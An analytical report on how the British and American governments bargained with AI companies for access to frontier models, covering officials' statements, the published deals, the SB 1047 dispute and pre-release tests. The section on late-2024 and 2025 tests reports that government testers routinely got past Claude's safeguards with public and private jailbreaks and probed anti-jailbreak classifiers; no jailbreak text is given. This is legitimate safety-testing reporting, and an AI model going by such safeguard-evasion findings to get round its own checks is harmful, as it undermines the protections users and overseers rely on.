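
In the example, one government and one company meet once, but real governments and AI companies deal with each other repeatedly. Coglianese and colleagues think this helps regulators, who can punish a firm later if they catch it misleading them. It could also make officials timid, because an institute that publishes a harsh finding about one model may worry about getting access to the next.

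Competition among companies should usually help a government. If one developer refuses access and its rivals agree, the refusal looks bad, and officials can still learn a good deal from the rivals. But competition helps much less if officials want to test the most capable model and only one company has it.

Concern for its reputation could raise or lower what a company wants in return for access. The company may like to tell customers that government experts examined its model, and that benefit could outweigh all the drawbacks of giving access. But it may also fear that the experts will find something embarrassing. The government's testers also risk their reputation, particularly if they find nothing wrong with a model that later causes harm.

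Other governments affect what each side can do without a deal. Britain could learn something from American tests if the two countries shared results, and would then need less from the companies. A company that disliked Britain's terms could work with the American government alone.

Another assumption in the example is that a concession harms the government exactly as much as it benefits the company. Delaying a safety rule might save a company a little money and expose the public to a much larger risk. Officials who did not bear that risk could agree to a bad bargain and still think they had done well.

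## Was dependence what moved officials to negotiate?

Bargaining theory explains why a poorly informed government might do better by making deals than by giving orders, but it can't show whether British and American officials made deals for that reason. The best evidence of their motives is what they said and did in 2023 and 2024.

People who attribute the deals to dependence often run together three claims:

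- Ignorance: officials did not know enough to write good rules.
- Need: officials could learn what they wanted to know only if the companies cooperated.
- Fear: officials thought the companies would stop cooperating if the government regulated them.

Officials' ignorance explains only why they wrote no detailed rules, because a government that knows too little to set safety standards can still pass a law making companies disclose what they know. Officials' need for expertise and model access explains why they talked to the companies. Of the three, only fear explains why officials might give up rules they otherwise wanted.

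| Claim | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Ministers said so openly, though the prime minister put principle first | Leading officials asked for new laws anyway |
| Need | Well supported | Weak for the July 2023 commitments, stronger for the testing agreements of August 2024 |
| Fear | A few hints | The government's actions count against it |

### What British ministers said

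The week before the Bletchley Park summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*).

That complaint might have led to a law, but Sunak said Britain would not "rush to regulate". He called this "a point of principle", because his government believed in innovation and would always presume in favour of encouraging it. He also asked how, "in any case", anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". Taken literally, his words mean he would have been in no hurry to legislate even if he had understood AI well.

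Sunak's speech more clearly supports the claim that the government needed the companies. He said its efforts "depend on collaboration with the AI companies themselves", which had "trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". He said this access was why Britain was well placed to set up a safety institute.

Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, put more weight on how little anyone knew about the technology when he appeared before the Communications and Digital Select Committee a month later. He said the government had no objection in principle to legislation based on knowledge and evidence, but that for frontier AI neither yet existed anywhere in the world. He said the technology was "fully understood by precisely nobody". He expected binding requirements eventually but gave no date.

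Camrose also said that an advantage of voluntary commitments was that they brought the industry along, unlike a "top-down new set of rules". This slightly supports the claim that officials feared upsetting the companies, since it implies that the government might have lost some goodwill by imposing rules. But when the Bishop of Leeds asked what would happen if companies ignored the government's safety suggestions, Camrose replied that, if they had broken no existing rule, this would be "a piece of evidence to say that we need to regulate", and quickly. A minister who was very afraid of upsetting the companies would probably have given a softer answer.

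He did worry openly that copyright legislation might drive AI developers to countries where Britain had no control over them, so he wanted developers and publishers to agree on a voluntary code instead. Baroness Harding objected that one could say the same of any copyright law. He was talking about losing the companies' business, not AISI's access to their models.

### What American officials said

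Officials in Washington mostly described the voluntary commitments as a quick first step and said that laws should follow.

The evening before Vice President Harris met the heads of four AI companies in May 2023, an unnamed official told reporters that the government needed companies "to be our partners in this work". The same official promised to use existing legal powers and said that Biden wanted Congress to act, according to the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023).

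On the day of the July commitments, White House chief of staff Jeff Zients said that the government would need legislation to build up its own experts and then to get the authority to hold companies accountable, according to Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023). So he saw the lack of expertise and authority as problems for Congress to fix rather than as reasons not to regulate. His deputy Bruce Reed said that government would "have to do a lot more" and that he thought the companies recognized this. Biden said that managing the risks would require "new laws, regulations and oversight", The Washington Times (2023) reported.

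The following week, Secretary of State Blinken and Commerce Secretary Raimondo made a similar argument in a newspaper article, *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*. They called the commitments "a starting point for action" and stressed speed and American leadership rather than any shortage of knowledge. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action".

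Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, came close to rejecting the ignorance claim. In an interview that August, published as Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023), she agreed that AI models are opaque but compared them to medicines. She takes one every day without knowing exactly how it will interact with her cells, and clinical trials have made such drugs safe enough to use. She thought officials could learn enough about AI in the same way. She therefore treated poor understanding as a normal condition of regulating a technology, rather than as a reason to wait, as Sunak had. She also said that the market limits how far companies will go by themselves. Fortune's *The White House’s top A.I. official says regulation won’t give China advantages* (2023) reports that a few weeks earlier she had likened regulation to the brakes on a car.

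Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, gave the dependence explanation more support. On a June 2024 podcast (Washington AI Network, 2024), he said that because private companies had invented the technology, the administration had to work out what its relationship with them should be. It invited their chief executives to the White House to discuss voluntary commitments and worked with them on the text. He also said that what the government could compel was "ultimately a congressional question".

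Six months later, at a think tank event recorded in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan said that the government had "very little control over what companies put out". But he also called it "a wonderful thing" that private industry was paying for this kind of innovation, and said the administration had "tried to take a light touch". So he was describing what the administration preferred as well as what limited it. He was looking back more than a year later, so his account is weaker evidence of the original motive than what Zients and Reed said on the day.

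By 2024 American officials wanted access to models. In May, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the government would test all the most sophisticated models before their release, according to Tri States Public Radio's *Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo says "Congress needs to act"* (2024). She said in the same interview that only Congress could create fines or criminal penalties. No company had yet signed a testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, so the testing she promised depended on the companies' cooperation.

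Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the U.S. AI Safety Institute, sounded confident that the companies would cooperate. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), she called them "eager to work with us". She said the institute was not a regulator because AI was so new and fast-moving that her staff had to be nimble.

### Speed, Congress, ideology and investment

Speed, a divided Congress, a preference for light regulation and competition for investment could each have produced the same deals, but these explanations differ in what else they predict. If officials mainly wanted to act fast, they would have made deals even if they had plenty of experts, and followed them with binding rules as soon as they could. The White House did roughly this, and Boak and O'Brien (2023) report in *Biden signing new AI order* that Biden told his staff, "We can't move at a normal government pace." If Congress was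 the obstacle, the White House would have used whatever powers it already had, while a government with a majority would have legislated. The linguist Emily Bender told Tech Brew (2023) that the White House might "feel stymied by the split Congress" and want to look active. This fits the United States but not Britain, where Sunak had a majority. A government that preferred light regulation would have avoided new laws before companies offered access, and would still avoid them after its experts had learned enough to write some. A government competing for investment would treat gently any company that could move abroad, even one with no information the government needed. Sunak did say that leading on AI safety would attract jobs and investment. If officials negotiated because they depended on the companies, they would use the deals to get access to models, and would become tougher as they learned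 more.

### Two awkward facts for the dependence explanation

The July 2023 commitments gave the American government no right to test models. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2023) described companies testing their own systems and publishing the results. The companies also promised some testing by independent experts, but O'Brien and Miller noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Buchanan said on the podcast that companies did not send their test reports to the White House first, because the commitments were to the public as well as to the president.

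A government negotiating mainly to get access would probably have asked for it in its first deal. Officials may not have asked because the US AI Safety Institute did not exist yet and they had few people who could have used a right to test. In that case, the shortage of experts was a reason to ask for less rather than a reason to bargain. Officials could still learn something from the published results. Other promises, such as watermarks on AI-generated images, had little to do with teaching the government about frontier models.

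Just over three months after announcing the commitments, Biden signed the executive order that required developers to report their test results. If the White House had been afraid of losing the companies' cooperation, it probably would not have imposed requirements on them so soon. The companies kept cooperating, as the testing agreements of August 2024 show.

But the order was mild. Buchanan stressed that it did not limit what companies could develop, and few if any models were large enough to fall under the reporting duty. Officials might have been much more nervous about a law that let them block a release. The order is therefore good evidence that Washington was willing to risk annoying the companies a little, but we can't infer much from it about stricter measures.

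The order also weakens the claim that officials negotiated because they knew too little about AI. To demand a company's test results, they only had to know what to ask, not how to make a model safe, and they could improve their questions as they learned. Imposing a similar duty in Britain would have needed an act of Parliament, but not a much better understanding of AI.

The claim that officials needed the companies is better supported, because they still had to ask for access to the models themselves. Within the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security ran the compulsory reporting, while the institute arranged voluntary tests. Kelly explained that the bureau held the department's legal power. This division also meant that the officials asking companies for access were not the ones giving them orders, though there is no sign that anyone designed it for that purpose.

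### Was ignorance a convenient reason?

A more sceptical view is that ministers had already decided against a new law and that their ignorance gave them a respectable reason. This criticism applies mainly to Britain, since the Biden administration kept asking Congress to legislate.

The timing supports the view that dependence moved officials to negotiate. In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators. Camrose acknowledged to the Lords that the paper's tone had stressed innovation, "perhaps at the expense of safety", though he denied that this was true of its content. So ministers had chosen light regulation before they had a team that could test a frontier model or tell them how much they didn't know.

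Some experts also thought more was known about AI than Sunak suggested. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called Sunak's view "overly bleak" and said it ignored much research into how AI works and into its social and ethical risks. This is a better argument for regulating familiar uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, than for regulating frontier models, whose dangerous abilities researchers understood less well. But Sunak's remark about not rushing to regulate covered AI in general. The Morning Star reported that the Trades Union Congress wanted immediate protection for workers whose employers were already using AI to hire and fire. Such a law did not depend on understanding frontier models. Britain's main business lobby, the CBI (2023), welcomed the promise not to rush.

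The European Union's example also counts against Sunak's argument. In October 2023 the EU was finishing a comprehensive AI law after more than two years of work, Boak and O'Brien reported. European officials had no obvious advantage over the British in understanding the models. Much of their law dealt with risky applications rather than frontier models, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that a government could legislate on AI without understanding all of it.

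A poorly informed government can also have reason to pass a law, if the law makes companies disclose what they know. Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a left-leaning think tank, agreed with Sunak that companies shouldn't assess their own work, and concluded that Britain needed well-resourced, democratically accountable supervisors.

However, ministers spent heavily on the taskforce and AISI to remedy the government's ignorance, which would have been strange if that ignorance had been only an excuse. Lizzie Greenhalgh, one of Camrose's officials, also told the Lords that starting without a law let AISI "crack on with things right now" instead of waiting for Parliament. Neither she nor Camrose ruled out legislation.

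Both views are probably partly right. British ministers did lack knowledge, but they would probably have avoided a new law in 2023 even if they had known more. If so, dependence explains why they built an institute and asked companies for access, but it does much less to explain why they did not make access compulsory. The period after 2024 was a harder test of the dependence explanation, because AISI had its experts by then and ministers still had to decide whether to legislate.

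## What did governments and companies exchange?

Britain and the United States announced six deals related to frontier model access between June 2023 and July 2025. The companies' promises were mostly short and loosely worded, and in two cases nobody published an agreement.

| Deal | Text published? | How it could end | If a company did not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023, access for Britain | No, only the prime minister's description | Not stated | Not stated |
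| July 2023, White House commitments | Yes | Companies meant to keep them until similar regulations took effect | No penalty |
| November 2023, Bletchley Park statement | Yes | No end date | No penalty |
| August 2024, US testing agreements | No, only a press release | Not stated | Not legally binding, and no consequence announced |
| February 2025, Britain and Anthropic | Yes | No exit terms | Not legally binding |
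| July 2025, Britain and OpenAI | Yes | No exit terms | Not legally binding |

### The promises of 2023

Rishi Sunak announced the first deal on 12 June 2023. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), he said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". A week later, *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (The Next Web, 2023) reported that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

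Because of the word "or", a company could offer only priority access and still say it had kept its promise. Early access presumably means access before the public gets it, but priority access could mean being served before other customers on a model already on sale. Sunak also did not say how early the access would come, or whether testers would get versions with fewer safeguards.

In July 2023, seven companies promised at the White House to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023) allowed them to do this by founding or joining a forum, and committed them to working closely with governments "as appropriate". They could probably have kept this promise through an industry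 body that sometimes briefed officials.

The commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then on the market. The companies also promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property and to limit access to people who needed it for their jobs. This was a sensible precaution against theft, but a company could also have cited it as a reason to deny government testers access to the weights.

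The Bletchley Park statement of November 2023 came closer to pre-release testing. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments recognized "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", before and after release. Governments and the companies at the session also recognized the importance of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. The statement did not commit any company to handing over a model.

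The statement was also a weak basis for British testing of American models. It gave each government a role in testing models "developed within their countries", and most of the companies present developed theirs in the United States. Governments of countries where a model was sold but not developed kept any existing responsibilities to protect their citizens, and could hope to receive other countries' test results.

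People later described the agreement differently. Sunak, in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, called it a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models together before and after release. Six months later, the AI Safety Institute wrote only that the companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations". TIME made the strongest claim, reporting that nine companies had agreed to share their models with government institutes for testing before release. The companies may have promised more in private than in the statement. If so, nobody outside the meeting could hold them to it, which became a problem in 2024 when reporters began asking why several models had come out without early British testing.

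By February 2024, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing AISI to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if they revealed risks, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. No policy prevented a company from releasing a model that AISI had found risky.

### Firmer words in Washington, vaguer ones in London

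The American agreements of August 2024 were the clearest of the six on access. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each was a memorandum of understanding that set up a framework for the US AI Safety Institute to receive "major new models" from OpenAI and Anthropic "prior to and following their public release". Sunak's phrase had left that timing ambiguous.

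NIST did not say which models counted as major, how many days testers would have or what kind of access they would get. Haven points out that NIST also did not define what test result would call for action. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

Britain's two memoranda of 2025 are public, and neither contains a promise of access to models before release. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the UK government and Anthropic said they would "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI through Anthropic's partnership with AISI, but they did not give the partnership's terms. Most of the document is about using AI in public services and supporting the economy.

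The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is looser still. OpenAI and the government agreed to work together to understand risks, and this work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. They also planned to look at data centres and at uses of OpenAI's models across government. AISI may well have had firmer private arrangements with both companies, since each memorandum mentions an existing partnership. But a minister could not use the public versions to support a complaint that a company had withheld a model.

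### What the companies received

The best-documented benefit to the companies is free testing and advice. NIST said its institute would suggest safety improvements to OpenAI and Anthropic, working closely with AISI. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Jackson that the collaboration drew on the institute's "wide expertise" and strengthened the company's ability to find and reduce risks. The agreement was about a day old, so Clark was expressing a hope more than reporting a result, though Anthropic had already worked with AISI on a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

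It is harder to tell how much the companies learned about biological, nuclear and cyber threats. We can infer that they probably learned something, because a government tester who reports that a model gives useful help with a pathogen passes on some expert knowledge. None of the published deals promised the companies threat intelligence. OpenAI asked for classified threat intelligence in March 2025, which suggests it wanted more than it was getting.

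The companies received public credit immediately. The British government's press release from the Bletchley summit quoted the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic welcoming the new institute, and ministers presented the companies as partners in making AI safe.

The companies also expected governments to hear their views on future rules. They described the July 2023 commitments as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said in the company's *Moving AI governance forward* that the commitments would contribute "specific and concrete practices" to policymakers' discussions of new laws. A year later, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Jackson that he looked forward to working with the US institute to "inform safety best practices and standards". These statements are good evidence that OpenAI wanted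 influence, but they don't establish that it got any particular rule changed.

After signing a memorandum with the British government in February 2025, Anthropic was also chosen to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main public website. Anthropic describes the project as building on the memorandum. Both British memoranda state that they do not prejudice future procurement decisions, so this is not proof of a trade. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* speculated that regulators who depend on OpenAI's tools would be more likely to favour the company, but gave no evidence that the company intended this.

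The benefit that critics mention most, restraint in regulation, is the least documented. No published text from 2023 contains a promise to hold off on new rules. The White House introduced the July commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". (OpenAI reprinted the commitments without that introduction, though it linked to the original.) In a speech that October, Sunak promised not to rush to regulate and praised the companies for giving Britain privileged access, but he did not describe this as an exchange. There may have been a private understanding, or the companies may not have needed one because they could see that Sunak's government had no wish to legislate.

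### The case for sharing voluntarily

The companies preferred voluntary deals partly because they disliked being regulated, but also because nobody yet knew how best to test a frontier model. In a July 2024 letter about a proposed California law, Anthropic (2024) wrote that its leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy, then found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. It called such policies "wet clay" and warned that rigid rules could lock the industry into poor practices. Under a voluntary deal, testers and engineers can change the tests the following week, whereas officials might need months to change a regulation.

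This is a strong argument against a law that prescribes particular tests, but a much weaker one against a legal right of access.

Voluntary deals were not always quicker to arrange than compulsory measures. The Commerce Department sent out its compulsory survey within three months of President Biden's executive order, while the US institute took about ten months from its announcement to sign its first testing agreements, though it was asking for more and also had to hire staff. Britain got its promise much faster, in June 2023, but partly by leaving out details that the companies were still asking about the following February.

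Secrecy was the other main reason. Every office that holds unreleased models or records of how a company made them is another place they could be stolen from. Haven describes a trade-off between protecting the companies' technology and encouraging them to share it with a growing number of national institutes, and suggests building a secure common interface through which institutes could test models. In a voluntary deal, a company can insist on such protections before sharing anything, and can refuse to share if it doubts the government's security.

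A law could also protect trade secrets, for example by punishing officials who leak them. A company's control over what it shares reassures only people who trust the company. Anthropic (2024) conceded in an August letter to California's governor that the public and lawmakers had "no way to verify" whether companies followed their safety plans, and that nothing prevented a company from making misleading statements about its test results.

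### Federal testing as an argument against SB 1047

Both of Anthropic's letters were about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to adopt safety plans and undergo outside audits if their models cost more than $100 million to train. The state could have sued companies that broke the rules. Opponents of the bill repeatedly pointed to the voluntary work going on in Washington.

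OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August. It argued that the federal government should handle national security risks because agencies such as NIST and the US AI Safety Institute had the necessary expertise, and it listed the July 2023 commitments among the steps already taken. It also used the government's shortage of experts as a reason for California not to regulate, warning that states competing for scarce staff would "dilute the already limited expertise across agencies". Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

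Two days later a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) made much the same argument, citing its members' White House commitments and draft guidance from the US institute as proof that the federal government was acting.

On 29 August, the institute announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and California's senate approved SB 1047. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it was "important that this happens at the national level", which Jackson read as a criticism of the bill. By the next day, two technology trade associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), had told Governor Gavin Newsom that leading AI firms were "working closely with the AI Safety Institute". The institute had only just signed the agreements, so it could have had few if any results from them.

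Some opponents objected that the federal work was too unfinished to build on. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote in a letter that the bill relied on NIST guidance that did "not yet exist". That objection is hard to reconcile with the claim that California could safely leave the matter to the federal government.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of the risks of how people used them. Newsom (2024) also cited the US institute's work on national security guidance as an example of the evidence-based approach he wanted, but added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. The voluntary federal work gave him a supporting argument, but there is little reason to think he would have signed the bill without it.

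Anthropic is the main counterexample, since it evidently gave the federal government access without treating that as a substitute for state law. In July 2024 it said it would not support SB 1047 as written, but would if lawmakers made a list of changes. Lawmakers made many of the changes, and on 21 August Anthropic told Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It doubted that Congress would act in time, and suggested that California could use the US institute's guidance in its own regulations. Eight days later the institute announced its agreement with Anthropic.

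### OpenAI's offer of March 2025

Opponents of SB 1047 had used voluntary cooperation as an argument against a law. OpenAI went further and proposed a trade on 13 March 2025, after the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. In the company's submission, Lehane (2025), its vice president of global affairs, outlined a partnership that would continue what he called a "tradition". The government would get "learnings and access, where appropriate", and companies would get relief from the 781 AI bills that American states had proposed that year.

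The Commerce Department would run the partnership, perhaps through a "reimagined" US AI Safety Institute. Companies would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". In return for keeping officials informed about risks and new capabilities, they would get:

- classified intelligence about threats, and tools for dealing with them;
- an easier route to government contracts, including national security work;
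- strong protection for any information they shared;
- protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on frontier model security, with SB 1047 as the example.

Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) fairly summarized this as relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary access to models. Lehane complained about all 781 bills, which covered far more than frontier models, but the exemption he spelled out covered only rules on frontier model security. He was much more specific about what companies would receive than about what they would give. The submission did not set a minimum level of access or specify when a company would have to provide it. The published deals of 2023 and 2024 show no such "tradition" of exchanging access for relief from regulation.

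The trade was also odd because the federal government would gain the access while the states gave up their laws. The Commerce Department could not have overridden those laws by itself, because only Congress can do that, as Lehane acknowledged in a footnote. Google also wanted federal policy to override state AI laws, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*.

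In August 2025, OpenAI proposed an arrangement that did not need Congress. In a letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as complying with the state's frontier rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. He argued that national bodies could run tests "that a state simply cannot do", because the tests required sensitive information and national security expertise.

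The two options were very different. The EU's code helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, which is backed by fines, whereas the American agreements of 2024 were not legally binding. Lehane did not say what would happen under California law if a company left its federal agreement or if its model did badly in the tests.

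## How much access did governments get?

Governments tested a growing number of models before release, but only those that companies chose to share. They mostly did this by giving the models tasks and reading the answers. In May 2024 AISI could cite one model it had tested before release. Two years later its American counterpart, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models the public had never used.

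The table lists the main publicly known tests up to summer 2026. Testers rarely disclosed how long they had. For the two joint tests in late 2024, they mentioned only "a limited period".

| Date | Model | Tested by | Before release? | Access | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By March 2024 | One unnamed frontier model | Britain | Yes | Not disclosed | Only that a test took place |
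| March 2024 | Claude 3 | No British test before release | – | None before release | – |
| April 2024 | Several models already available | Britain | No | Public versions | Headline results |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Britain | Yes | Near-final version | A mention by Anthropic |
| October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Britain and US | Yes | Limited period, safeguards on | Joint technical report, without British biology results |
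| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Britain and US | Yes | Limited period, early version without all safeguards | Joint technical report |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Britain | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Google's confirmation five months later |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Britain and US | Yes | Several versions of a filter against jailbreaks | Anthropic's summary |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Britain | Yes | Pre-release version, with its full written reasoning | Report in April 2026 |
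| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Britain | Yes | Long attempts at simulated cyberattacks | Results six days after the announcement |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Britain | Not on general sale | As in April | Results |
| By May 2026 | More than 40 evaluations | US | Some before, some after | Often with safeguards reduced or removed | The total, but no list |

### The missing tests of early 2024

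In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given AISI access to their models before release. According to a summary of the story in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, only London-based Google DeepMind had let AISI test a model first. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful publicly available model at the time, without leaving time for AISI to test it.

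The companies gave different explanations. Anthropic's Jack Clark called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that Meta, as an American company, should have to follow only American rules. People at other developers worried that testing could leak trade secrets or delay a release.

Clark's point was reasonable, since AISI was only a few months old and companies were still asking how long its tests would take. But Anthropic soon overcame the difficulty, giving AISI a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. AISI shared its results with the American institute.

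Meta's argument would have ruled out British testing however well AISI organized it. This mattered more for Meta than for its rivals, because Meta published its models' weights. A company that sells access over the internet can withdraw a model if a late test goes badly, but Meta could not take back weights that people had already downloaded.

In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety at first treated the missing tests as a failure to keep commitments made at Bletchley Park. When the newsletter appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader doubted that the companies had promised anything beyond the summit's published statement on testing, which did not commit them to handing over models. Someone replying for the newsletter said that there had probably been some verbal agreement and that the companies had violated its spirit, but conceded that nobody could show a breach of a specific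 written commitment. The same person found it odd that none of the companies had denied making a commitment.

Others had also understood that the companies promised access. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* listed an agreement "for developers to submit their models to testing" among the summit's concrete results. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* named Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as having committed to give access before release. Both organisations may have relied on what ministers said.

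The written record supports the companies' side. They did not deny making a promise, but that is only weak evidence that they made one, since a company has little to gain from publicly contradicting a prime minister. However, they also let ministers spend five months describing the deal as a commitment to joint testing, and took the credit for it.

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) gave a more positive account. In May 2024 it reported that it had tested one frontier model before its developer deployed it, and that leading companies were showing "real engagement". Still, one model was little compared with the access Sunak had announced eleven months earlier.

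Access improved over the rest of the year. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reports that AISI had tested 16 models by November, presumably including the public models it had tried in April. Officials said companies came forward because AISI was "world leading". They also said a promised law would make it easier to work with more companies, so they evidently did not expect AISI's skill alone to persuade every company.

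### The joint tests of late 2024

The best-documented tests followed the American agreements of August 2024. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and then o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December.

In their report on the Anthropic model, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the work as follows:

1. Staff ran early versions of the tests on practice tasks and looked for technical faults that could make the model seem weaker than it was.
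2. They changed the instructions and the virtual environments to fix those faults.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They reviewed the results, corrected a few remaining bugs and wrote up their findings.

In many tests the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a task and a list of tools, then ran each command it proposed and sent back the result until the model finished the task or ran out of steps.

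The institutes compared each model with others already on the market. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Test | Score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Hacking at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Improving machine learning models, where 100% is the most humans achieved (US) | 57% | 48% |
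| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% |
| o1 | The same 40 hacking challenges, ten attempts each (US) | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | Hacking at "apprentice" level (UK) | 46% | 46% |
| o1 | Hacking at the easier "technical non-expert" level (UK) | 79% | 90% |

Some of these differences are small. On the 40 public challenges, Claude solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* warns that smaller differences may fall within the margin of error.

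The tests of Claude's safeguards gave a clearer result. American testers got past the safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks. British testers could routinely get past them using both public and private jailbreaks. Both institutes pointed out that other developers' models had the same weakness.

The biology results were more mixed, and AISI did not publish its own. The American institute gave Claude multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, it did much worse than human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. When the testers gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Testing it only without tools would therefore have underestimated the model.

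Lack of time seriously limited the testing. The institutes expected ordinary users to discover techniques the testers had missed, and thought longer tests with more resources would support firmer conclusions. They also spent much less on each task than hiring a person to do it would have cost, so a determined user with a bigger budget might have got more out of the models. They warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether a model was safe to release.

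A further problem with the o1 test was that OpenAI had given the institutes an early version that often made mistakes when using tools and formatting its answers (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Staff added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but a better version might have scored higher. The early version also lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public one. The institutes therefore made no claims about any other version of o1, including the one OpenAI was about to sell.

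Both developers saw initial findings before release. The institutes published their Claude results four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* came out 13 days after o1 did. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety document released with the model, mentioned the government tests but left out their results. Outsiders could not tell from these publications whether the findings had changed what the companies released.

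### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the tests of 2025

Google DeepMind had been the most cooperative company in early 2024, so the row over its Gemini 2.5 Pro a year later was more surprising. Google released the model to the public in March 2025 as a "preview", without the usual document describing its safety tests. It published a six-page version of that document three weeks later and a longer report in late June.

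In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They accused Google of breaking the commitments it signed at the Seoul summit, where companies promised to report on their models' risks and disclose whether outsiders such as government institutes had helped to test them. They also complained that Google had refused to confirm whether AISI had taken part in the testing.

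Google then told Nolan that AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5 as part of its "development process", and that Google was keeping its commitments. That wording suggests a test before release, but Google gave no date, so AISI may have received the model only after the public did.

The lawmakers wanted companies to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, so that a company could not delay its safety report by calling a release a preview. They also asked Google to publish the names of its outside testers and exact dates. With that information, Parliament could have checked whether AISI was getting early access, rather than having to rely on a company's press office.

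AISI's work with Anthropic went deeper that year. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both institutes tried to break several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks, before Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Testing several versions was better than a single short test just before release, because Anthropic could fix a weakness and have the institutes try again. Anthropic said the findings helped it strengthen its defences.

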